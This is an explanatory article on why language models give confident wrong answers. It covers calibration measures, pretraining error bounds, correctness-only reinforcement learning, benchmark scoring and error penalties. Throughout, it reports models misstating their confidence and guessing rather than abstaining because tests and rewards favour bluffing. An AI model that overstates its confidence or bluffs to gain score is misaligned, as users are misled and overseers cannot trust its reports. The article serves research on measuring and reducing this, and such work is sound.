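# Penalising confident wrong answers and matching a language model's confidence to its evidence

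## Confidence, evidence and plausibility: the terms and the measures

A language model is a program that learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word (called a token), from a very large body of text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek use these models, and often give wrong answers in the same assured tone as right ones. Researchers usually call these confident wrong answers hallucinations. Two lines of work try to reduce them. One changes how tests and training score answers, so that a confident wrong answer scores lower than an admission of ignorance. The other tries to make a model's confidence match its evidence. Both need a way to measure confidence. Asking the model to state its confidence as a number is only one way, and it has its own problems.

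### One question, three quantities

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) report asking three assistants in November 2025 what PGGB stands for. GPT-5 gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 said the letters most commonly stand for Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund, a fund traded on the New York Stock Exchange. DeepSeek began with "Of course!" and answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong. One correct answer is the Production Guild of Great Britain, which appears in a diagram in the article.

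Plausibility is how likely an answer looks as text, given the patterns in the training data, whether or not it is true. The wrong answers are plausible because "Gaussian", "gradient" and "bandwidth" often appear together in machine-learning papers, and real investment funds have names like the one Claude produced.

Evidential support is how strongly the information available to the model favours an answer over its rivals. Four letters with no context give almost no support to any answer, but they do count against the fund, because its initials (P, H, G, G, I and F) don't include a B.

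Confidence is the probability a model gives, in words, numbers or token probabilities, that its answer is correct. None of the three assistants stated a percentage, but "Of course!" and "most commonly" expressed high confidence. Their answers were therefore highly plausible and confident but had almost no support. A wrong answer given with high confidence, or without any sign of doubt, is a confident error. The better reply would have been an abstention, meaning "I don't know" or a question about where the letters came from.

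Models also make confident errors on questions that don't involve obscure abbreviations. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) collects 167 wrong answers from six laboratories' models. The models had to rate their own confidence from 0 to 100, and the rating was above 80 in 120 cases and below 50 in only 15.

### Three ways to obtain a confidence

The easiest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask for it. Verbalised confidence is the confidence a model states in its reply, and anyone can request it from any chatbot, even one whose maker reveals only the text. It tends to be too high. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models of the 2024–2025 generation in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* and found an average stated confidence of 88% in answers that were right 79% of the time. Small models' stated confidence can be much less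 informative. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong.

The confidence a model states also does not always behave like a probability. Confidences in four mutually exclusive options should add up to 100%. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), the average totals ranged from roughly 135% to 243% when the user supplied the answer, and from 198% to 315% when the answer appeared as the model's own. Stated confidence also depends on how the request is worded. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) kept two models' answers to 99 trivia questions the same and asked for confidence in several equivalent ways. The stated confidence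 changed by 0.04 to 0.08 on average, which moved 4% to 9% of the answers across a cut-off of 0.8.

Token probabilities provide a measure of confidence without asking the model for one. A model assigns a probability to every candidate for each token, and the probability of its whole answer is the product of the probabilities of the tokens it produces. This product tends to be lower for longer answers, so researchers often use the geometric mean instead. Three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 have a product of 0.36 and a geometric mean of about 0.71.

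This number reflects the model's confidence in its wording as well as in its facts. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*: "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" split the probability three ways although they are the same answer. Written reasoning, by contrast, inflates the number. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that when a model reasons in text first, the reasoning has typically settled the answer before the answer line, so the tokens on that line look nearly certain however good or bad the reasoning is.

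The remaining option is to put the same question to the model many times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and measure the share of replies that give the most frequent answer. Disagreement can reveal that the model is guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3, asked three times for Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, as he was born in autumn. For longer answers, Farquhar and colleagues group the samples by meaning and measure how widely they spread over the groups, a quantity they call semantic entropy.

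However, sampling can only catch errors that vary from one sample to the next. A model that has learned a common misconception will repeat it every time. Meyer and colleagues drew three extra answers per question. All three agreed with the original answer in four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight.

These signals can conflict for the same answer. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, compared token-based and stated confidence in four models and concluded that each partially reflects a richer signal inside the network. Stated confidence was worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, but it still helped to predict when a model would abstain. A claim that a model "is calibrated" therefore means little unless it specifies the signal. For ordinary users, what matters is the text, including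 hedges and refusals, which Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, treat as a signal in its own right.

### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Discrimination is how well confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones, regardless of the exact confidence values.

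A model can have one without much of the other. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least an even chance of settling, state a probability for each, and then attack them for about three weeks. After an audit, 87 conjectures remained. The stated probabilities averaged 0.617, which implies about 54 solutions. The model found nine. That is terrible calibration, but the ranking had some value: the model solved 4 of the 17 conjectures it had rated at 0.75 or above, and only 5 of the other 70. A mathematician could have used the list to decide where to start. (Nine successes are few, and several of them fell to shared arguments, so the evidence for good ranking is thinner than it looks.)

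Three measures are standard, and a small example shows what each one picks up. Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets six right.

| Answer | Confidence | Outcome | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | right | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.9 | right | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.9 | right | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.9 | wrong | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.7 | right | 0.09 |
| 6 | 0.7 | right | 0.09 |
| 7 | 0.7 | wrong | 0.49 |
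| 8 | 0.2 | right | 0.64 |
| 9 | 0.2 | wrong | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.2 | wrong | 0.04 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and hit rate in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers. At a confidence of 0.9, the model got three of four answers right, a gap of 0.15. At 0.7 it got two of three right, a gap of 0.033, and at 0.2 it got one of three right, a gap of 0.133. So ECE = 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.033 + 0.3 × 0.133 = 0.11.

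The Brier score is the squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), averaged over answers. Lower is better. The last column adds up to 2.23, so the score is 0.223. More than a third of the total comes from answer 4, the one confident error. If an answer's true chance of being right is p and the model states q, the expected score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), which is lowest when q equals p. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule, and the property makes the Brier score useful as a training reward.

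AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as how often one would win a bet that a randomly drawn correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn incorrect one, with ties counting as half a win. Six correct and four incorrect answers make 24 pairs. The correct answer has the higher confidence in 13 pairs and ties in 7, so AUROC = (13 + 3.5)/24 = 0.69. Random confidence scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

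Another model could give the same ten answers with a confidence of 0.6 on each. It is right 60% of the time, so its answers fall into a single bin where confidence equals accuracy, and its ECE is zero. Although the model is perfectly calibrated, its confidence is no help in deciding which answers to check, because all 24 pairs are ties and AUROC is 0.5. *JUCAL* (2026) calls this kind of substitution "absurd" because it achieves a perfect ECE by discarding all the information about individual cases. The Brier score is only slightly worse for this model, at 0.24 against 0.223 for the earlier one.

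Real systems show the same split. Damani and colleagues scored several confidence signals for a seven-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers combine facts from several paragraphs. One signal came from a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal state as input.

| Confidence signal | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ten answers above | 0.11 | 0.223 | 0.69 |
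| The same ten, with 0.6 on each | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 |
| Stated probability, 87 conjectures (Khaitan and colleagues) | 0.513 | 0.351 | 0.714 |
| Token probability, HotpotQA (Damani and colleagues) | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| Probe, HotpotQA (Damani and colleagues) | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.55 |

The probe had a respectable ECE, but its scores barely ranked right answers above wrong ones. The model was right 63% of the time, and giving every answer a confidence of 0.63 would have produced a Brier score of 0.233, slightly better than the probe's. Token probability was poorly calibrated but ranked answers well. Poor calibration is often easier to fix than poor ranking because, as Kumaran and colleagues point out, a rescaling that keeps the order of the answers can improve ECE and leave AUROC unchanged.

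None of these figures is as reliable as its decimal places suggest. ECE, for example, depends on how the answers are binned. Putting all ten answers from the example into one bin lowers ECE from 0.11 to 0.03, because overconfidence in the high-confidence answers cancels underconfidence in the low-confidence ones. Using many bins is also a problem, because some end up with one item or none, as Pavlovic (2025) shows in *Understanding Model Calibration*.

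An average over a whole test can also hide overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones. Michael and colleagues had models guess a person's age at death and state the chance that the guess was within a given number of years. Life tables supply the true probability for this task. On the hardest version, the models stated a 34.2% chance when the true probability was 9.6%, while on easy versions they tended to be underconfident.

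Grading also matters, because a correct, confident answer that is marked wrong looks like a confident error. When Meyer and colleagues checked the apparent errors by hand, one model's accuracy rose from 86% to about 91%. With the corrected labels, the models' stated confidence ranked answers very well (AUROC 0.956 and 0.937), better than sample agreement did (0.765 and 0.790). These figures are imprecise because each model made only eight or nine errors.

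These measures have faults, but they are easy to compute because they need only a confidence for each answer and a judgement of whether it is correct. Yet Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration figures in the technical reports of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

### Support, and what humility would mean

Calibration and discrimination compare confidence with outcomes, not with evidence. The basic measure of evidence is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The odds that the claim is true after seeing the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

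Suppose a claim starts at even odds, and a source reports it. If the source was three times as likely to report the claim if it is true as if it is false, the odds become 3 to 1, or 75%. If two more sources of the same quality investigate independently and also report it, the odds become 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 to 1, or about 96%. But if the other two copied the first, the odds stay at 3 to 1. Once the first report exists, the copies would appear whether the claim is true or false, so each has a likelihood ratio of 1. If the sources partly share an origin, the justified confidence falls between 75% and 96%.

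The starting odds matter too. If the odds in favour of the claim began at 1 to 9, the three independent sources would raise them only to 27 to 9, which is again a probability of 75%.

The same arithmetic explains why agreement among samples is weak evidence. Ten replies from one model share their training data and their prompt, so they are probably closer to copies than to independent pieces of evidence. The arithmetic also applies to the opening question, where the letters PGGB are equally probable whether the asker means Perfect Guard Group Buy or the Production Guild of Great Britain. The likelihood ratio between the two meanings is therefore 1, and the letters are not evidence for one over the other.

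*Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (Li, Shung and Stadie, 2026) describes a patient who has been tired for two months and seems iron deficient, until further blood tests reveal celiac disease, an autoimmune condition that hinders iron absorption. Tiredness fits both a simple iron deficiency and celiac disease, and the further tests distinguish them. Li and colleagues call the information available to a model at a given moment its evidence state; here the term covers the question and the evidence shown with it. Hardly anyone can write down likelihood ratios for a real case like this, so Li and colleagues measure support indirectly, by how often the model answers correctly from a given evidence state.

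As a working definition, epistemic humility then means having confidence no higher than the evidential support, and being ready to abstain or revise when that support is weak or changes. It does not require sounding modest. A model can be humble and 96% confident in a claim backed by three independent sources, but not if the three are copies of one source. The definition sets only an upper limit on confidence, so a model could satisfy it by doubting everything. That would also be a failure, because it leads to over-abstention, which means declining questions the model would have answered correctly often enough to be worth answering. The required accuracy depends on how bad a wrong answer is, and so on the error penalty.

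Much of the training described below uses reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, a rule gives each one a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that high-reward answers become more likely. The most common rule for reasoning models gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so "I don't know" gets the same reward as a confident wrong answer.

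## Where confidence without support comes from

Each stage of building a chat assistant can produce confident errors for its own reason, and a remedy for one cause may do nothing about another. Pretraining fits a network to a large body of text to produce a base model. Post-training, much of it reinforcement learning, turns the base model into an assistant. Along the way, developers compare versions on standard tests and keep the ones that score well.

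### Pretraining produces errors even from true text

Base models repeat some falsehoods because their training text contains them. But Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, proved that a base model should be expected to make errors even if every training text were true.

Their argument compares writing with judging. They imagine a quiz called Is-It-Valid. Half of its items are valid texts, which come up as often as they do in the training distribution, and half are errors picked at random. A language model can take this quiz without further training: it accepts a text as valid if it gives that text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Theorem 1 links the model's mistakes on the quiz to the errors it makes when it writes:

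err ≥ 2 × err_IIV − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the chance that a text the model generates is an error, err_IIV is the share of the quiz the model gets wrong, and |V| is the number of valid texts. The ratio |V|/|E| is usually small because there are many more ways to be wrong than right (a question about someone's birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones). The last term, δ, is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the texts above the cut-off and their total probability in the training distribution.

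The factor of two comes from the make-up of the quiz. An error that the model wrongly accepts makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the quiz, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice as much. If the valid texts that the model wrongly rejects make up 30% of the training distribution, they make up 15% of the quiz. If δ is zero, 30% of the model's output also falls below the cut-off. Valid texts can account for very little of that 30%, since each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so nearly all of it is errors, which is almost twice the 15%.

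The theorem doesn't rule out models that never err. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors, but its δ is close to 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing, as Horokh and Rizzo (2026) point out in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture by Kalai. A model that only repeats its training examples also makes no errors, but it gives no probability to valid texts outside its training data, so its δ is as large as the share of those texts.

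Pretraining discourages both of these escapes. Suppose a model gives the texts above the cut-off 70% of its probability when they make up 60% of the training distribution. Scaling those probabilities down would improve its predictions, so training should do that. Kalai and colleagues show that δ is the slope of the training loss under such a rescaling, which is zero once training has settled. This is a weak kind of calibration, because it involves a single cut-off and concerns the probabilities of texts, not the confidence a model states.

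### Facts that appear once

Theorem 1 doesn't say which texts a model will misjudge. Spelling follows patterns, and base models rarely misspell. Birthdays follow none. For arbitrary facts of this kind, Kalai and colleagues prove in their Theorem 3 that, with a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of training examples and |E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. The singleton rate, sr, is the share of the N examples that state a fact found nowhere else in the training data.

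Suppose 100 million training examples state birthdays, and 20 million of them give a birthday that appears only once, so the singleton rate is 20%. With 364 wrong dates, the second term subtracts 0.5 percentage points and the third about 1.5. If δ is zero, at least 18% of the birthdays the model gives will be wrong. With only a million examples and the same singleton rate, the third term grows to 12 points and the lower bound falls below 8%, so the rule of thumb that the error rate matches the singleton rate needs a lot of data. The bound can't be raised much, because Kalai and colleagues also construct a calibrated model whose error rate is at most about the singleton rate.

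Facts seen once can predict errors about facts never seen. The link is an estimate by Alan Turing, which I. J. Good published in 1953. It estimates the missing mass, the probability that the next example will be something new, as the share of examples so far that occurred exactly once. This works because an example removed at random from the data is missing from the rest exactly when it occurred once. So if 20% of birthday mentions are of birthdays that occur only once in the data, about 20% of future mentions will give a birthday that the model has never seen.

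The training data contain no information about those birthdays. Because the model can't depend on an answer it hasn't seen, Kalai and colleagues' proof can treat the correct date as if it were picked after training ended. On these facts the model does no better on the quiz than a coin flip. Its misclassification rate is therefore at least about half the missing mass, and the factor of two in Theorem 1 raises this bound to about the full missing mass.

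The result is based on the assumptions that every training text is true, each fact has one wording, and questions arrive with the same frequencies as in the training data. Dropping these assumptions would probably produce more errors. Answers are also assumed to be random and independent of one another, which suits birthdays better than birthplaces, where a surname can be a clue. "I don't know" counts as a valid response throughout, so adding abstentions to the training text doesn't remove the problem.

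The theorem also applies only to base models and other models with a small δ, so it does not prove that hallucination is inevitable, though it is sometimes read that way. Kalai and colleagues note that a program would never hallucinate if it used a fixed list of answers and a calculator, and output "I don't know" for everything else.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by controlling how often facts recur. They trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 statements about films. As the share of one-off facts rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated statements that were false rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. The theory allows this slope of one half, rather than one, because miscalibration rose at the same time.

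Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned small transformer models on invented biographies and again found fewer false statements when fewer facts were one-offs. They also made calibration worse on purpose. Repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut false statements by roughly 40% in T5-Small, a small model from 2019. In GPT-2, whose design is closer to that of current chatbots, late repetition made things worse and early repetition gave a reduction of only 8–10%. The experiments support the direction of the theory, but they say little about its size in a model trained on trillions of words. (Kalai and Vempala, who proved the original bound, reviewed the paper.)

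### Errors about facts that appear often

Invented references to books and articles don't fit the one-off account. Authors publicise their work, so a title tends to appear on personal pages, CVs and publication servers, and in other papers' reference lists. Few references should be one-offs, yet models have been notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues reply that the singleton rate sets only a lower limit on errors, and that a poor model can make more. A neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would, even when they appear many times in the training data.

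An error in counting letters shows the same cause more clearly. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and it answered 2 or 3 each time. The model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, not as letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in text before answering, spells the word out and correctly finds one D. If the two models had similar training data, as Kalai and colleagues assume, missing facts can't explain why V3 fails where R1 succeeds.

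This suggests a rough way to tell the two causes apart. If a better model trained on the same data gets the answer right, the weaker model's representation caused the error. If no model could work out the answer from the data, as with a birthday the data doesn't include, the data lacked the support for an answer.

Pretraining explains wrong answers better than it explains confidence in them. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) measured confidence as the share of a model's sampled answers that agree in meaning. Base models that answered directly were reliably well calibrated across four question sets and model sizes from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. Instruction-trained models and base models that reasoned step by step before answering were not reliably well calibrated.

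This explanation resembles the argument about δ. If a model is 70% confident on questions where it is right 60% of the time, lowering the probability of its most likely answer would reduce its training loss. But the model can make that correction only if it can predict from the question how likely it is to give that answer. When it reasons first, the answer may not be predictable until the reasoning is done.

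A base model that doesn't know someone's birthday may spread its probability over many dates, even though each date it writes reads like a fact. This spread can be used to detect that the model doesn't know the answer, but later training can remove the spread.

### Training that pays only for correct answers

Correctness-only training, with its reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, gives a model no reason to express doubt.

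In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), Ma, Wen and colleagues tracked the confidence of Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, while they trained it this way on mathematics problems. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. To isolate overconfidence, they computed ECE only over the bins where confidence exceeded accuracy, and this figure rose from 0.312 to 0.362. The model became more accurate during training, but its confidence rose more than its accuracy. This result comes from one model on one short exam, though *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) also takes overconfidence as the starting point for its method and states that calibration does not emerge from a correctness reward.

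Ma and colleagues attribute the rise to the expected reward on a question, which equals the total probability the model gives to correct responses. Moving probability from a wrong response to a correct one always increases this reward, and holding some back never does. Any mixture of correct responses gives the same expected reward, so their conclusion that the best policy puts all its probability on a single response is slightly too strong, but the reward does not discourage such a collapse. The learned certainty then carries over to similar questions where the favoured answer is wrong.

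Rewarding only correct answers can also make models less likely to abstain. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) made competition problems unanswerable, for example by deleting a necessary number. Every question came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know. Training on ordinary problems with rewards only for correct answers cut refusal rates by more than 80% in some cases. Afterwards, Qwen2.5-7B refused 1% of the unanswerable problems and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused none. Every training problem had an answer, so the models were never rewarded for refusing.

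The training algorithm can also add overconfidence. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a widely used algorithm for reasoning models, samples several responses to the same question. It subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes responses with a positive result more likely.

In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) used GRPO to train models to predict the probability of yes-or-no events. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model had given to what actually happened. This is a proper scoring rule, so training should have favoured honest probabilities. In a simulation with 20 categories of event, GRPO instead pushed the predictions to the extremes, 0.01 or 0.99. In a second experiment, Qwen3-4B predicted whether disabling a gene would strongly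 affect a cell.

| Algorithm | ECE, simulation | ECE, gene experiment | AUROC, gene experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 0.72 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.72 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 0.72 |

RLOO and PPO, two other reinforcement-learning algorithms, don't divide by the group's standard deviation. Accuracy was nearly the same for all four, so measuring only accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

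To see how the division causes the harm, suppose an event has a true probability of 0.7 and the model samples the predictions 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9.

| Prediction | Reward if the event happens | Reward if it doesn't | Average reward | Average after GRPO's adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | −0.36 | −1.20 | −0.61 | −0.54 |
| 0.8 | −0.22 | −1.61 | −0.64 | +0.10 |
| 0.9 | −0.11 | −2.30 | −0.76 | +0.44 |

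The honest prediction has the best average reward. When the event doesn't happen, the rewards for different predictions are far apart, which should penalise a prediction of 0.9. Dividing by the standard deviation shrinks this large spread and enlarges the small spread seen when the event does happen, so each occurrence of either outcome counts about equally. Because the event happens more often than not, the boldest prediction then comes out ahead. The distortion gets worse as predictions grow bolder.

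This experiment shows that even a reward designed to produce honest probabilities can fail if the algorithm distorts it. Later papers, including *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, cite it as evidence that correctness rewards cause overconfidence, but the experiment did not use a correctness reward.

### Selection by accuracy

Tests influence a model even when nobody trains on them, because developers use the scores to choose data, methods and versions. Most tests measure the share of correct answers, so a blank scores the same as an error. If a model's best guess has a probability p of being right, guessing scores p points on average and abstaining scores 0, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero. Random guesses at 3,650 unknown birthdays would score about 10 points and produce about 3,640 errors, while a model that answered "I don't know" every time would score 0. Kalai and colleagues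 point out that giving the model a search engine doesn't change this, because guessing still raises the expected score whenever the search fails.

The effect is large enough to reverse a ranking. Kalai and colleagues tested two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |

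GPT-5-mini had lower overall accuracy than o4-mini, but when it gave an answer it was right 43% of the time, against 21% for o4-mini. When both models were instructed to guess, GPT-5-mini scored slightly higher, at 21.8% against 20.2%, so its lower accuracy without that instruction came from abstaining rather than from having less knowledge.

To find out how common such scoring is, Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks behind four prominent leaderboards in June 2025.

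| Benchmarks | How they score | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA, MMLU-Pro, MuSR, BBH | Multiple choice or exact match | None |
| Omni-MATH, MATH (hardest level) | Match with a reference answer | None |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Multiple choice or match with a reference answer | None |
| IFEval | Automatic checks that the text follows instructions | None |
| SWE-bench | Whether a software fix passes its tests | None |
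| WildBench | A language model grades replies from 1 to 10 | Partial |

Even WildBench may favour bluffing. Its scoring instructions give 3 or 4 points to a reply that doesn't help the user, which could include "I don't know", and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations. Some graders also accept long wrong answers as correct.

The survey is small and covers only headline measures. HELM, the framework behind one of the leaderboards, includes other tests where "I don't know" can be the right answer, and Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error. Anthropic has since reported a score that subtracts wrong answers from right ones. The survey shows that an incentive to guess exists, but measuring how much of today's overconfidence it causes would require developing similar models under different scoring rules.

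### Whether incentives are enough to explain it

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) rejects the incentive account altogether. It argues that an answer is a guess only if the model could have withheld it, and a transformer (the standard design for language models) must always produce a next token. On this view, rewards could change the style of the output but not the need to produce it.

This objection fails as stated, because "I don't know" is also a sequence of tokens, and GPT-5-mini gave a reply of that kind to 63% of the SimpleQA questions. Training can also make such replies more common, though not in every model. When Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded refusals on them, Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate on such problems rose from 1% to 73%, and its accuracy on ordinary problems fell by 0 to 8 percentage points. The refusal rate of a smaller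 model, with 1.5 billion parameters, stayed at about 1%.

A better objection is that a model may not recognise its own errors. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) studies questions where the prompt determines the answer but a familiar association suggests a different one. For example, when asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, many models recommend walking, although the car has to be there to be washed. On 500 everyday questions of this kind, the number of errors ranged from 18 (Gemini) to 182 (DeepSeek).

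Hu and colleagues also had models choose between two similar scientists after reading a description that ruled one of them out. Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% across eight set-ups. In many of the error cases, the model answered correctly when asked about the deciding fact alone, so it had the knowledge but failed to use it.

In these cases, the model favours a plausible answer over one the evidence supports, and ignorance has little to do with it. Hu and colleagues attribute this to associations that are frequent in the training data. Their theorem doesn't establish that, since it assumes that the prompt doesn't shift the balance between the two candidates. The questions are also designed to mislead, so the error rates don't carry over to ordinary use. Still, rewarding abstention would do little for a model that is already highly confident in its answer.

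Telling models the penalty for a wrong answer doesn't solve the problem either. When Kalai and colleagues announced a penalty of 3 or 9 points for each wrong answer on SimpleQA, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all scored below zero, so each would have done better by never answering. Either the models' estimates of their chances of being right were wrong, or the models didn't use those estimates to decide when to answer.

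Supporters of the incentive account can reply that a single instruction can't undo the effects of developing a model for accuracy. They can also argue that recognising the limits of one's knowledge is easier than answering correctly. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a small model with no Māori, which can answer "I don't know" to a question in the language, while a model with some Māori has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right.

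*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that limits of data and learning guarantee some errors, and that scoring rules that reward guessing add to them. This middle position fits the evidence best. If it is right, a penalty should work best on errors like the invented birthdays, where the model's answers vary between attempts and the penalty can act on that variation. It should reduce the car wash error much less if the model recommends walking every time.

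## Setting the penalty for a wrong answer

When a test counts only correct answers, a guess can gain points but never lose them. Subtracting points for wrong answers removes that advantage. The number of points subtracted, called the error penalty (L), sets the probability of being right above which an answer scores better on average than "I don't know".

### From a penalty to a threshold

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. If an answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

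p − (1 − p)L

Answering pays when this is above zero. Collecting the terms in p gives p(1 + L) > L, so answering pays when

p > L/(1 + L)

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold (t). Solving for the penalty gives L = t/(1 − t), which is the threshold written as odds. With a penalty of 3, answering is worthwhile only when the odds of being right are better than 3 to 1.

The table applies this to a model that is 60% sure of an answer, assuming that the 60% is accurate.

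| Penalty L | Threshold t | Expected score for answering | Expected score for abstaining | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | Answer |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2 | 0 | Answer |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 | 0 | Abstain |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3.0 | 0 | Abstain |

The model knows the same amount in every row, and only the stakes differ. (In their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues give the penalty for a threshold of 0.75 as 2. This is a slip, since a penalty of 2 goes with a threshold of two-thirds.)

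The expected loss from making the wrong choice between answering and abstaining grows with the distance between p and the threshold t. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) derive this loss as (1 + L) × |p − t| in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*. When L is 9, answering at 60% loses 10 × 0.3 = 3 points, as in the last row, while answering at 88% loses only 0.2. Small mistakes in choosing L therefore do little harm. Raising L from 3 to 4, for example, moves the threshold from 0.75 to 0.8, which changes the decision only for questions where p is between those values.

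### Paying for abstentions instead

A test can create the same incentive without negative scores. It gives 1 point for a correct answer, t points for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. Answering then scores p on average and abstaining scores t, so answering is the better choice when p is above t, as before.

Subtracting t from these scores and then dividing by 1 − t converts them into penalty scores. With t = 0.75, the scores 1, 0.75 and 0 become 0.25, 0 and −0.75 after the subtraction, and 1, 0 and −3 after the division. The conversion is the same for every answer, so both versions rank any set of models the same way. Kalai and colleagues use the abstention reward in their experiment because it is easier to understand. If "I don't know" earns 75% credit, a model should answer only when its answer is more than 75% likely to be right.

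The gaps between models change size depending on whether the scoring rewards abstention or penalises wrong answers. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) compared two ways of deciding when to answer. At a threshold of 0.9, their scores differed by 0.006 points per question with the abstention reward and by 0.063 with the penalty. Anyone reading such a score needs to know which version produced it.

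### Chow's rule and negative marking

The threshold long predates language models. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, Chow (1970) worked out the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that can reject an input instead of classifying it. For example, a mail-sorting machine could pass an envelope with an illegible address to a clerk.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives a version of Chow's rule in which an error has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of c. The system should classify an input only if its best answer has a probability above 1 − c. With c = 0.2 the threshold is 0.8, which corresponds to an error penalty of 4. The system doesn't need to know the exact probability, because it should answer whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96. Deciding when to abstain is therefore easier than stating a calibrated confidence.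 But the rule is optimal only if the system's estimated probabilities are on the correct side of the threshold, and an overconfident system that follows it will answer too often.

Exams that deduct points for wrong answers use the same idea, known as negative marking. Kalai and colleagues list India's JEE, NEET and GATE exams, the AMC mathematics competitions in the United States, and earlier versions of the SAT, AP and GRE tests. A small penalty can remove the gain from blind guessing. On a question with five options, a blind guess is right one time in five, so losing a quarter of a point per error makes its expected score 0.2 − 0.8 × 0.25 = 0. With that penalty, answering raises the expected score whenever confidence is above 0.2, a threshold that would be far too low for most uses of a chatbot.

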